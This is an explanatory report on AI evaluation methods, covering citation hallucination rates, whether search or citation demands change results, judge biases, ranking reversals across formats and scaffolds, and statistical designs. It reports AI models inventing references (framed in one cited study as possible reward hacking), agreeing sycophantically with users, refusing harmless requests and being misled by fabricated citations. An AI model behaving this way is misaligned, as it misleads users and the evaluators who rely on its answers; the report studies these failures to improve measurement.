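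A low rate can also come from giving fewer references. Given the same prompts, DeepSeek V3.1 produced 6,023 references that passed the stricter check, nearly twice GPT-5-mini's 3,149. A researcher who plans to check every reference might prefer DeepSeek's longer list.

Every model made more citation errors when Naser asked for "recent and influential" work (74.1% across models) than for "seminal and foundational" work (55.0%). Both rates are well above the overall rate of 42%, so they must come from only part of the data. They are better evidence that recent papers are harder to cite than of how often models cite them incorrectly.

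### What else the request changes

Asking for references may also affect the rest of the answer. *C²-Cite* (2026) found that on one set of science questions, models trained to add citation markers gave less accurate answers than models trained without them. The paper suggests that the markers disrupt how the model usually writes. But this result comes from one dataset and one way of training, so it is weak evidence about what happens when someone simply asks a commercial model for sources.

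Asking for references also tends to produce a longer answer, which has more room for claims and mistakes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a design that deals with this by asking each question in four forms: alone, with a demand for at least two academic citations, with permission for the model to say it isn't sure a source exists, and with a request for at least three substantial paragraphs. If the demand for citations causes more errors than the request for length, the difference is less likely to come from length alone.

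The model can also answer first and add citations afterwards, as one prompt in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) instructs. If the evaluator saves the answer before asking for sources, the request can't affect what the model claimed. But the model may then look for a page that fits a claim it has already made, whether or not the claim is right.

### Whether search prevents invented references

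A model with web search could look up each paper before citing it. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 fields of computer science, with search off and on. A program checked the titles against bibliographic databases and the web. About half of all the references were invalid.

| Model | Invalid references, offline | Invalid references, online | Change |
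|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.7% | 13.8% | −0.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% | 22.3% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 59.0% | +16.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7% | 59.3% | −0.4 points |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 75.8% | 68.1% | −7.7 points |
| Average of all 13 | 52.7% | 54.8% | +2.1 points |

The average rise comes mainly from GPT-5 and a small ByteDance model. The rate changed by less than a point for nine of the 13 models, which is surprising if they were looking papers up. Some may have had search available but seldom used it.

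This is weak evidence that search doesn't help. Xu and colleagues turned on search and step-by-step reasoning together, so the two effects could have offset each other. They also controlled both settings through a third-party service, and say the results may not reflect each company's own search system. A clearer test would change only search and report how often each model searched.

The prompt also demanded an exact number of references and told the model not to return an empty list. A model asked for ten papers that knew of only six suitable ones had to invent four or break the instructions. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) instead allowed models to abstain from answering legal questions that required citations. Llama 3.1 8B then abstained 37.3% of the time and Mistral 7B only 1.7%. Misleading answers became less common, but the share of correct answers stayed near zero.

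Two models appear in both Naser's audit and the one by Xu and colleagues. DeepSeek V3.1's citation hallucination rate was 28.9% in Naser's audit and 14.2% in the other, while Llama 4 Maverick's was 33.5% and 45.8%. The audits covered different subjects and used different prompts and matching rules. Neither was harder for both models, since DeepSeek did better in the audit by Xu and colleagues and Llama did worse. A model's citation hallucination rate in one audit therefore can't be assumed to hold in another.

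### One text, two scores

When citations are part of the score, the same text can get very different marks. Suppose a model writes a short report with ten claims, and someone checks the claims and their sources.

| Invented claims | Correct? | Does the cited source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Yes | No, the link is dead |
| 7 | Yes | No, the page covers the subject but lacks the fact |
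| 8 | Yes | No source given |
| 9 | No | Yes, the page contains the same error |
| 10 | No | No, the page gives a different figure |

Eight of the ten claims are correct, so the report scores 80% for correctness. The same text scores 50% if each claim also needs a supporting source, because only claims 1 to 5 are both correct and supported.

A third possible score ignores whether the claims are true:

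citation support = claims that their cited source supports ÷ claims with a cited source

Here the score is 6/9, or 67%, because claim 9 passes and claim 8 doesn't count. An answer can score well on this measure by faithfully summarizing a false page.

The choice also affects whether a model gains by leaving claims out. If it deleted claims 6, 7 and 8, five of the remaining seven claims would be correct, all with a supporting source. Correctness would fall from 80% to 71%, while the score that requires support would rise from 50% to 71%. A lawyer who must defend every statement might prefer the shorter report, but someone looking for ideas to investigate would lose three correct claims.

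### Whether the cited page supports the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured something close to citation support for 14 models acting as deep-research agents, which search repeatedly and write a report with links. Software extracted each claim and its link from the reports. The team then checked whether the link worked, and a judge model decided whether the page was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the facts stated. The team had first calibrated the judge's fact checks by hand on 50 to 100 examples.

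| Model | Queries with a validly cited report | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
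| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right subject could trust these reports too much. GPT-5.4's links all worked and nearly all led to relevant pages, but fewer than half of the pages supported the claims they were cited for. Completion rates also matter, because Pixtral Large had a higher support rate than GPT-5.4 but produced a validly cited report for only one query in six.

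The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call "factual accuracy", measures whether the cited source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. The judge failed a claim if the source contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the matter uncertain, so a true claim with a poor citation failed, as claim 7 did in the example. The software also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so a link intended only for the last sentence could cause the earlier ones to fail.

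Companies whose models cited more tended to have lower support rates. OpenAI's models gave the most citations, and their support rates were 39% to 59%, compared with 52% to 77% for Anthropic's. Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model combining more passages is more likely to mix them up. But these models differ in many other ways, and the pattern has exceptions, since GPT-5.2 had a higher support rate than three of Anthropic's five models.

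An experiment on two of the models is better evidence because it changed only the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, while relevance stayed above 92%. The abstract gives the average fall as 42 "percent", but this is in percentage points. The relative falls were about 79% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.6.

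The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the figures for two calls may rest on very few claims. The 78.6% rate, for example, could come from 11 supported claims out of 14. The experiment also changed how much the models could search, not how many citations they had to give, so asking for fewer citations after the same amount of searching could still improve support.

### The quality of the cited page

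A page can support a claim and still be a poor source. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores cited pages from 1 to 5 on eight measures: relevance, factual accuracy, objectivity, freshness, clarity of layout, and how accountable or authoritative the author, owner and website are. It scored 3,996 pages that 12 systems, including chatbots, Google Search and three search tools built for AI, returned for 100 queries.

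GPT-5 came first with 89.1 out of 100. The other 11 systems scored between 78.3 and 83.4, a range of about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The grader was a language model whose average score for a page differed from the human graders' by 0.20 points. Errors that small should mostly cancel out over hundreds of pages, unless the grader consistently favours a certain kind of site. The team checked the grader on only 45 hand-graded pages, which they had also used to choose its examples, so the ranking below GPT-5 is uncertain. One of the researchers also works for the company behind Gensee, the search tool that came third.

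Jin and colleagues conclude that source quality "highly affects" answer quality. Their evidence includes a comparison of nine systems on multi-step factual questions, where GPT-5 had both the best sources and the most correct answers (18.3%). The relationship was less consistent among the other systems. GPT-4o had a higher source score than Perplexity's Sonar Pro (81.5 versus 78.5) but half as many correct answers (5% versus 10%). The source scores were averages over all 100 queries, only 20 of which were multi-step factual questions. A capable system may also be good at both choosing pages and answering questions, without one causing the other.

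In a more controlled test, two versions of DeepSeek V3.2 each used Gensee and a lower-ranked search tool, Tavily. Switching from Tavily to Gensee raised the source score of the version without reasoning from 70.1 to 76.0, but lowered that of the reasoning version from 75.8 to 74.1.

*Verified Misguidance* (2026) scored citations from ten models on whether the source suited the question and whether the answer represented that source faithfully. It found a trade-off between the two scores that depended on the provider. An evaluator who reports only one of them could favour a provider that does badly on the other.

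### Whether judges reward citations

Many evaluations ask people or models to pick the better of two answers without giving them a rule about sources. Citations can still affect the result if judges prefer how cited answers look.

In *Search Arena*, people put their own questions to two unnamed models with web search and voted for the answer they preferred. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected more than 12,000 votes between March and May 2025. Answers that cited more sources tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the team also had a language model check whether each citation supported its claim. They estimated the link between citations and votes with a model of this form:

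chance that answer A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βx))

Here x is how many more citations of a given kind A has than B, on a standardised scale, and β is how strongly that difference is linked to A winning. Voters favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, with β at 0.273 for irrelevant citations and 0.285 for supporting ones. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, one extra unit of x would give A a 56.8% chance of winning for irrelevant citations and 57.1% for supporting ones.

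These are correlations, so something else about heavily cited answers may have won the votes. Experts also seem to respond differently to citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers had judged cited answers to scientific questions and could look at the sources. After accounting for length and content, an answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 points less likely to win, while one that drew on more varied sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. A smaller set of 169 comparisons showed the same pattern.

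The studies may disagree partly because they counted differently. Miroyan and colleagues counted sources, while Hou and colleagues separated the variety of sources from the total number of citations, including repeats. Voters in both studies may like to see several sources, and the researchers may have disliked seeing the same ones repeated. The researchers were also judging answers in science, where they can probably spot irrelevant references more easily than a member of the public asking about the news can.

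The four judge models Hou and colleagues tested favored varied sources more strongly than the researchers did, but disagreed about the number of citations. More citations made an answer 12.8 points less likely to win with one judge and had no clear effect with two others. None of the judges could open the sources. Scrambling the words in the reference titles, or giving wrong past years or future years, lowered all four judges' preference for the answer by 6 to 20 points. Attaching the wrong link to each title lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, although every link would take a reader to the wrong page.

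Fabricated citations can also make a model judge choose a wrong answer. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 500 pairs of right and wrong answers and added invented studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong ones.

| Judge | Chose the right answer | After a warning about such cues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% |
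| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% |

The study doesn't report how often the judges chose correctly on the unaltered answers, so some of these mistakes may have nothing to do with citations. Another of its tests makes that less likely. On questions from the same benchmark, the same judges chose correctly 92% to 99% of the time when the study had made the wrong answers sound confident and the right ones hesitant. The warning also named the problem, which an evaluator can do only for biases they already suspect.

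Asking a model whether a reference exists is unreliable. When Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, the models judged only 38% correctly on average, even with search on, while guessing would have got half right. A program that looks up the title in a database is better.

### Citations and refusals

No published experiment seems to test whether requiring citations changes how often models refuse harmful requests. The studies above were not designed to test this. Khurana and colleagues asked about ordinary facts, saw refusals in fewer than 2% of answers, and excluded those refusals from their error rates.

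The closest evidence comes from *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (2025), which compared several ways of making models cite on questions they should have declined because they had neither the knowledge nor a suitable document. Llama 3 8B declined between 1.5% and 28.8% of these questions, depending on the method. The citation method can therefore affect how often a model declines, but the comparison had no version without citations.

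Asking for citations could make a model refuse harmful requests more or less often. It might lead the model to search when it otherwise wouldn't, and in the experiments on search, relevant pages made several models more likely to help. It might also make a harmful request look like academic work. But a model might decline because it can't find a reference, and a grader could mistake that for caution about the harm.

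An evaluator could separate these possibilities by giving a model the same harmful and harmless requests in three forms: alone, with a demand for references, and with a request for an equally long answer without references. Running all three with and without search would show whether the demand itself changes refusals or only leads the model to search more. The grader would also need to record the reason for each refusal.

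## Whether test conditions change which model ranks first

A condition that affects two models equally leaves the gap between them unchanged. An interaction changes the gap, but not always the order. For two models A and B:

A's lead in the new condition = A's lead in the old condition + (effect on A − effect on B)

Suppose model A leads model B by 5 points on typed questions. If switching to spoken questions lowers A's score by 8 points and B's by 4, A still leads by 1. If it lowers A's score by 12 points and B's by 4, B leads by 3. A change in test conditions reverses a ranking only when it favors the trailing model by more than the leader's margin, so models with similar scores change places most easily.

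### Text and images

Several models change rank on the MMLU questions in REST depending on whether the questions appear as text, as images or as a mixture of both. Van Sprang and colleagues tested 15 models, and the table shows six of them.

| Model | Text | Mixed | Image | Image minus text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.1% | 87.3% | 85.1% | −5.0 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.3% | 86.5% | 87.8% | −1.5 points |
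| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4% | 77.2% | 77.0% | −7.4 points |
| Mistral-Small | 84.1% | 78.9% | 82.5% | −1.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83.3% | 84.1% | 83.5% | +0.2 points |
| InternVL3-14B | 82.9% | 81.4% | 83.0% | +0.1 points |

The top-ranked model among the 15 changes from Claude Haiku 4.5 on text to GPT-5-mini on images. GPT-4o-mini also drops from above Mistral-Small, Qwen and InternVL3 on text to below all three on images.

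Some of the leads on text may be due to chance. This part of REST has roughly 10,850 questions, so the standard error is a little under 0.4 points for one score and about half a point for the gap between two models. GPT-4o-mini's 0.3-point lead over Mistral-Small is less than one standard error, so the two are effectively tied on text. Its leads of 1.1 points over Qwen and 1.5 over InternVL3 are two to three standard errors, so they are probably real. On images, it trails all three by at least 5.5 points, or about ten standard errors, which is too large a gap to be due to chance.

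These estimates are rough because they treat the scores as independent, although the models answered mostly the same questions. Each score also covers only the questions that the model transcribed correctly, which excluded 9.4% of questions for InternVL3 and 2.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the 1.5-point gap between them may come from the excluded questions.

*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a reversal only if one model leads by a statistically significant margin in one condition and trails by a significant margin in another. Across eight languages, 7 of 15 pairs of judge models met this rule for a reversal. For example, GPT-4o scored 35.6 points above GPT-5.4 in English and 11.3 points below it in Spanish.

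By this rule, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-Small have not swapped places, because neither clearly led on text. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini are a borderline case. Claude's lead on text is about 1.9 standard errors, which would pass if they were the only pair tested. But 15 models make 105 pairs, and a few of those would pass by chance.

### Luck at the top of a leaderboard

The model in first place often got there partly by luck, which statisticians call the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes replacing a single ranking with the probability that each model holds each rank. An evaluator can estimate these probabilities with a bootstrap, which draws a new set of tasks at random from the old one, ranks the models on it and repeats this many times. Judging by the standard error above, GPT-4o-mini would beat Mistral-Small on text in only about three-quarters of such draws. *Prompt-Dependent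 Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that many apparent differences in rank on a large set of human votes disappear once the analysis allows for uncertainty.

The same caution applies to rank changes caused by token limits. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), the best model changed with the token limit on all three benchmarks. On a set of maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B led clearly at limits from 256 to 1,024 tokens, and GPT-OSS 20B led at 4,096. GPT-OSS 20B's lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), so this case does not meet the stricter rule.

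On a set of hard science questions, a 4,096-token limit cut off 59.7% of Qwen3 32B's answers. Models can therefore rank differently with a token limit than without one. A company that pays by the token may care more about the ranking with a limit.

The grader can change how models rank even when their answers stay the same. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions given to LLM judges without changing their meaning. When the judges marked reading-comprehension answers as correct or incorrect, rank positions changed in 43.3% of the comparisons between wordings, and GPT-4o's rank ranged from first to third. When they rated open-ended conversations, the order never changed. Each task had only 100 samples, so a few changed verdicts could be enough to swap two closely matched models.

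### One scaffold, opposite effects

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gives the full results of the scaffold study that *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* described in February. Six models each answered 2,617 benchmark items in each of four set-ups, for a total of 62,808 answers.

In the first set-up, the model answered directly. In the second, known as ReAct, it could use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad before answering. The third added a critic, a second copy of the model that reviewed the draft and could prompt one revision. In the fourth, map-reduce, the model split the task into sub-questions, answered them separately and combined the results. Gringras preregistered the hypotheses and the analysis plan.

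A later revision excluded 2,696 answers and changed several of the February figures. Of these answers, 2,000 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the questions were intended for Gemini 3 Pro. All 2,000 were from the test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. The February account had ranked Gemini last on that test, so that ranking was based on answers from the wrong model.

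The next table shows how often the other five models resisted agreeing with the user.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |
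| All five | 33.8% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 34.2% |

Map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8, but barely changed the average. Opus ranked first in the other three set-ups and third under map-reduce. With about 500 questions per model, Opus's lead over GPT-5.2 in the direct set-up is about two standard errors, and GPT-5.2's lead under map-reduce is more than four. This is a better example of a change in first place than the one in REST, although it too is only one pair among several.

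The content of the sub-questions may explain this. When Opus split up a task, its sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in about half of the cases. It avoided agreeing with the user in 18.7% of those cases, compared with 46.0% when the sub-questions left those details out. Llama repeated them in only a quarter of cases. This pattern doesn't establish the cause, because Gringras found it after the fact and a model may repeat the user's views on the items where it is most likely to agree anyway.

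The February estimate was that restoring the multiple-choice options recovers 40% to 89% of the loss from map-reduce. In the revision, it recovers 91% for Opus, 40% to 66% for three other models, and none for Llama.

### Multiple choice and open answers

Gringras also gave five models the same 220 items as both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The headline result in February was that the models' pooled score on BBQ, the social-bias test, rose from 83.0% safe with answer options to 99.2% safe without them. In the revision, the multiple-choice score is 94.3%, which reduces the gap from 16.2 points to 4.8.

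| Model | Sycophancy resisted, options | Sycophancy resisted, open | BBQ safe, options | BBQ safe, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | 90.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | 94.2% | 97.5% |

The open BBQ scores are too close to rank these models. Each score comes from 120 answers, so the 2.5-point gap between the best and worst is a difference of three answers.

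On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 leads when questions include answer options, and Opus leads when they don't. Gringras presents this as a case of format changing the models' ranking, but the comparison uses only 70 questions, asked with and without options. On the larger set of 500 multiple-choice questions, Opus beat GPT-5.2 by 6.5 points when both answered directly, so GPT-5.2's lead with options may reflect which 70 questions were in the sample.

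A judge model graded the open answers and a program graded the multiple-choice ones, so the judge may have been more lenient. Gringras used two controls to test this. On MMLU, which measures knowledge rather than safety, open answers scored 9.2 points lower than multiple-choice ones, whereas a judge that was lenient on everything should have raised the score. On factual questions about AI, the scores differed by only one point, but that control had ten questions and a confidence interval from −16 to +15 points, so it provides almost no evidence either way.

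The MMLU control helps but doesn't rule out leniency by the judge. The judge had separate instructions for each benchmark, so it could have been strict on MMLU and lenient on bias. Removing the options also makes a knowledge question harder, which could hide some leniency. A better check would be to have people regrade the open answers without knowing the first verdict.

Another control tested whether map-reduce lowered scores simply by making models reason for longer. On 200 items, asking for step-by-step reasoning without splitting up the task changed scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, depending on the model. Map-reduce lowered scores on the same items by 5.5 to 30 points, so longer reasoning alone can't explain the losses.

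### The predictions that failed

Gringras expected the critic to make models refuse more harmless requests, but neither version of the results supports this. The February account reported a fall in such refusals, and the revision reports a rise from 30.9% to 32.0% that is not statistically significant.

Map-reduce cut the score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 83.5% to 64.2%, although Gringras had predicted that no scaffold would affect it. The pooled safety score was almost level across the first three set-ups and then dropped under map-reduce, whereas Gringras had expected a steady decline as scaffolds became more complex. Gringras correctly predicted that the critic would reduce sycophancy, and the score improved by 2.1 points.

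These failures make the study more credible, because a researcher free to rewrite the hypotheses could have presented the map-reduce result as expected. They also show that it is hard to guess which conditions matter.

A risk of bias remained despite registration, because Gringras built most of the test software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Excluding Opus from the analysis shrinks map-reduce's pooled effect from −7.3 to −5.6 points, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant.

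### Whether one safety score can work

The February account claimed that no composite of these benchmarks "achieves non-zero measurement reliability". The claim rests on a generalizability coefficient, which measures how far differences between models' average scores would persist with other benchmarks and scaffolds:

G = lasting variance between models ÷ (lasting variance between models + variance from the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds)

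A value of 1 means the average ranks models perfectly, while a value of 0 means it reflects only which tests the evaluator happened to choose. The February estimate was 0.000, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.752.

That interval doesn't support the claim, because the data could not rule out a coefficient near 0.75, which would make the composite fairly dependable. The revised estimate is 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879, and it rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy test. The calculation uses only five models and four benchmarks, so this instability is unsurprising. Gringras now says that the data can't distinguish the composite's reliability from either zero or 0.88.

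In the pooled scores, Opus ranked first among the five models with complete data in all four set-ups, though its lead over second place fell from 11.8 points when answering directly to 1.8 under map-reduce. Llama rose from last to second. These rankings are steadier than the February account suggests, which also said that model rankings "reverse completely" from one benchmark to another.

Even so, a buyer has good reason not to rely on this composite. The revised figures imply that lasting differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, compared with about 4.5 points for error from the choice of tests. Gringras estimates that tripling the benchmarks to 12 and doubling the scaffolds to eight would raise G only to about 0.51.

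### Why a small share of variance can still matter

Some results from the same study suggest that scaffolds are a minor issue. Scaffold choice explained 0.4% of the variance in safety outcomes in the February analysis and 0.5% in the revision, while benchmark choice explained 19.3% and 15.1%. ReAct and the critic each lowered the pooled score by only 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as the smallest difference likely to affect a deployment decision.

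The variance figure is less reassuring than it sounds. By the same calculation, the choice of model explained only 1.5% of the variance, but that doesn't mean it hardly matters which model a company deploys. Most of the variance, 77.6%, is between individual answers within the same model, benchmark and set-up, because each answer is scored only as safe or unsafe.

The critic's 0.8-point fall is also misleading, because it combines a 7.6-point loss on BBQ with a 4.1-point gain on TruthfulQA. DeepSeek's TruthfulQA scores differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst set-ups.

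Rankings are more likely to change when interactions between models and test conditions are large relative to the consistent differences among models. The interaction between model and scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance, a third as much as the differences among models. The interaction between model and benchmark explained 1.9%, more than those differences did. Changing the benchmark is therefore more likely to reorder these models than changing the scaffold.

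### Comparing conditions on the same questions

A comparison is much more informative when the evaluator uses the same questions in each condition. For example, a model could answer 400 questions with search off and then the same 400 with search on.

| Invented results | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| Right without search | 260 | 16 |
| Wrong without search | 44 | 80 |

Accuracy rises from 69% to 76%. The 340 questions with the same result in both runs don't contribute to the change, which comes from the 44 gains and 16 losses:

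change = (44 − 16) ÷ 400 = 7 points

standard error = √(44 + 16 − (44 − 16)² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 = 1.9 points

With two separate sets of 400 questions, the standard error would be 3.1 points, and the evaluator would need nearly three times as many questions to match the precision of using the same questions for both runs. Comparing the runs question by question cancels the noise they share, so *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends reporting a confidence interval for the difference.

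Whether an analysis accounts for repeated questions can change its conclusion. When Gringras treated the direct and ReAct answers as unrelated samples, the interval for ReAct's effect ran from −1.7 to +0.2 points. Accounting for the repeated questions narrowed the interval to between −1.2 and −0.2 points, so it no longer included zero.

To find out whether a condition affects two models differently, the evaluator can extend the same method. If a₀ and a₁ are model A's marks on a question in the old and new conditions, and b₀ and b₁ are model B's:

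interaction = average over all questions of [(a₁ − a₀) − (b₁ − b₀)]

Separate confidence intervals for the effect of search on models A and B are a poor substitute for calculating the interaction, which is the difference between those two effects. Search may have a significant effect on A and a non-significant one on B even though the two effects are nearly the same size. The interaction is also harder to measure than a simple gap between two scores, because it combines four scores. If the scores were independent, matching the precision of a simple gap would take twice as many questions per condition.

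### NIST's mixed models

An evaluator with many models and conditions can estimate everything together. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report numbered AI 800-3, demonstrate this with generalized linear mixed models. A simple one looks like this:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β + uᵢ, where uᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here p is the chance that a given AI model answers question i correctly, β is that model's ability, and uᵢ is how much easier or harder the question is than average. The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value, whereas p must stay between 0 and 1. Statisticians call β a fixed effect because the evaluator cares about these particular AI models. They call uᵢ a random effect because the questions are a sample from a larger pool, and the equation describes how much their difficulty varies.

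*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses an equation of the same form to compare AI and human reviewers of scientific papers, with papers in place of questions. To study test conditions, an evaluator can add two terms:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β(model) + γ(condition) + δ(model, condition) + uᵢ

If every δ is zero, each condition shifts all the models equally on the log-odds scale and their order stays the same. Otherwise, the order may change. Equal shifts in log-odds can produce different shifts in percentage points. The change that takes one model from 50% to 60% would take another from 90% to only about 93%. Two models can therefore show an interaction in points but none in log-odds, so the evaluator also needs to check whether their order changes.

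Random effects help separate what Keller and colleagues call benchmark accuracy, the score on the benchmark's exact questions, from generalized accuracy, the expected score on all similar questions. NIST's *New Report* explains that generalized accuracy needs a wider confidence interval because another sample of questions might have been easier or harder. Two AI models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark even when there is no good evidence that one would do better on similar questions.

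The team tested the method on 22 models and three benchmarks. For generalized accuracy, it produced scores similar to those from simple averaging, with narrower intervals. The method can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Models averaged about 83% on both table word problems and logic problems, but were less consistent when repeating a logic problem than when repeating a table problem. An evaluator who ran each logic problem only once per condition could easily mistake that inconsistency for an effect of the condition.

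The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, including the one about how question difficulty varies. In the study of scientific reviewers, a comparison between the top-rated human and GPT-5.2 gave p = 0.046 when the researchers paired the reviews by paper and p < 0.001 with a mixed model. The mixed model may have used the data more efficiently, but its assumptions need checking if the conclusion depends on which method is used. Gringras had planned to use a mixed model but used ordinary logistic regression instead, with standard errors adjusted for repeated questions.

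### Twelve runs or five

Three input formats (typed text, images and speech), with search on or off and citations required or not, make 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. With 500 questions and three runs of each, that is 18,000 answers per model. Changing one factor at a time takes five combinations: typed questions with no search or citations, plus one each for images, speech, search and citations. This needs 7,500 answers but can't detect interactions between conditions, because no run changes two of them at once.

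Testing the effects of access route and web search separately can miss how they interact. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 safety and bias questions from two benchmarks to GPT-5.3 Instant through the ChatGPT website and through the API, the route that software uses. Through each route, they asked every question three times with search off and three times with it on, collecting 4,812 answers. With search off, the website was less accurate than the API on both benchmarks. With search on, the website was more accurate on one of them. An evaluator who had changed only one setting at a time would have wrongly predicted that the website would still be less accurate on that benchmark with search on.

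Encarnación and colleagues calculated that their audit needed at least 197 questions per benchmark to detect a small difference, which at 80% accuracy means a drop of about 8.5 points. The gaps between the two routes were only two or three points. The difference was statistically significant on one benchmark, but a study designed to detect gaps that small would need many more questions.

Running all 12 combinations can give a more precise estimate of search's effect than running five, even with the same total number of answers. If an evaluator can collect 1,200 answers, five combinations get 240 each, and the estimate compares 240 answers with 240. With 12 combinations, each gets only 100, but half of all the answers have search on, so the estimate compares 600 with 600. This estimate is search's average effect over the other settings. The gain is smaller if the evaluator uses the same 100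 questions for every combination, because those questions may not be typical.

A compromise is to test only the interactions that seem likely. Asking for citations may prompt a model to search, and a misheard spoken question may produce a bad search query. An evaluator could run typed questions in all four combinations of search and citations, then run images and speech with search on and off but without citations. These eight runs would test both possibilities, but not whether citations affect spoken questions differently.

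Researchers already make cuts of this kind. For REST+, van Sprang and colleagues needed 21 runs per question, or 22,785 per model, and dropped the mixed format because it would have added ten runs per question. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) offers a statistical method that uses a small number of trials to estimate how much a system's performance varies across configurations such as prompt templates. An evaluator could use this estimate to decide whether conditions matter enough to justify a fuller test.

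Test conditions can change which model ranks first because they affect models differently. In AgentREVEAL, fetching a page in response to a harmful request made most models more harmful but made DeepSeek-V3 less harmful. Testing the conditions on one model and applying the result to the rest would save the most money, but it would miss such differences. An evaluator comparing products can more safely test every model under fewer conditions than leave some models out.

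## What evaluation reports disclose and what standards ask for

Evaluators who can test only a few conditions can still report which ones they tested. Most published scores come without even the basic settings, judging by a public database of about 102,000 results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes the database, which collects scores from leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers. On 4 June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 30 reporting organisations, including developers and outsiders.

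The team sorted the results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, then checked whether each included the settings needed to rerun the test. The required settings were the token limit and temperature, plus, for tests of agents, others such as the agent's plan and the limits on its run. At least one required setting was missing from 48,698 combinations, or 96.5%. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. No agent result included the plan or the run limits.

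Developers disclosed less than outsiders did. The database held results from both developers and outsiders for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, outsiders' entries filled 16.6% of the basic fields, while developers' entries filled 0.0%.

Omitting the token limit from a report matters because changing the limit alone changed scores substantially in the original HarmBench study. Omitting the temperature may matter less. Some models don't let users set it, as REST reports for GPT-5-mini, so there may have been nothing to report.

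### Unpublished or just uncollected

The audit measures only what reached the database, which may be less than evaluators published. For example, the database includes scores from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. The firm's separate methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, has sections on testing parameters, prompt templates and the rules for extracting multiple-choice answers. If the database took only the scores, the audit would count those settings as missing.

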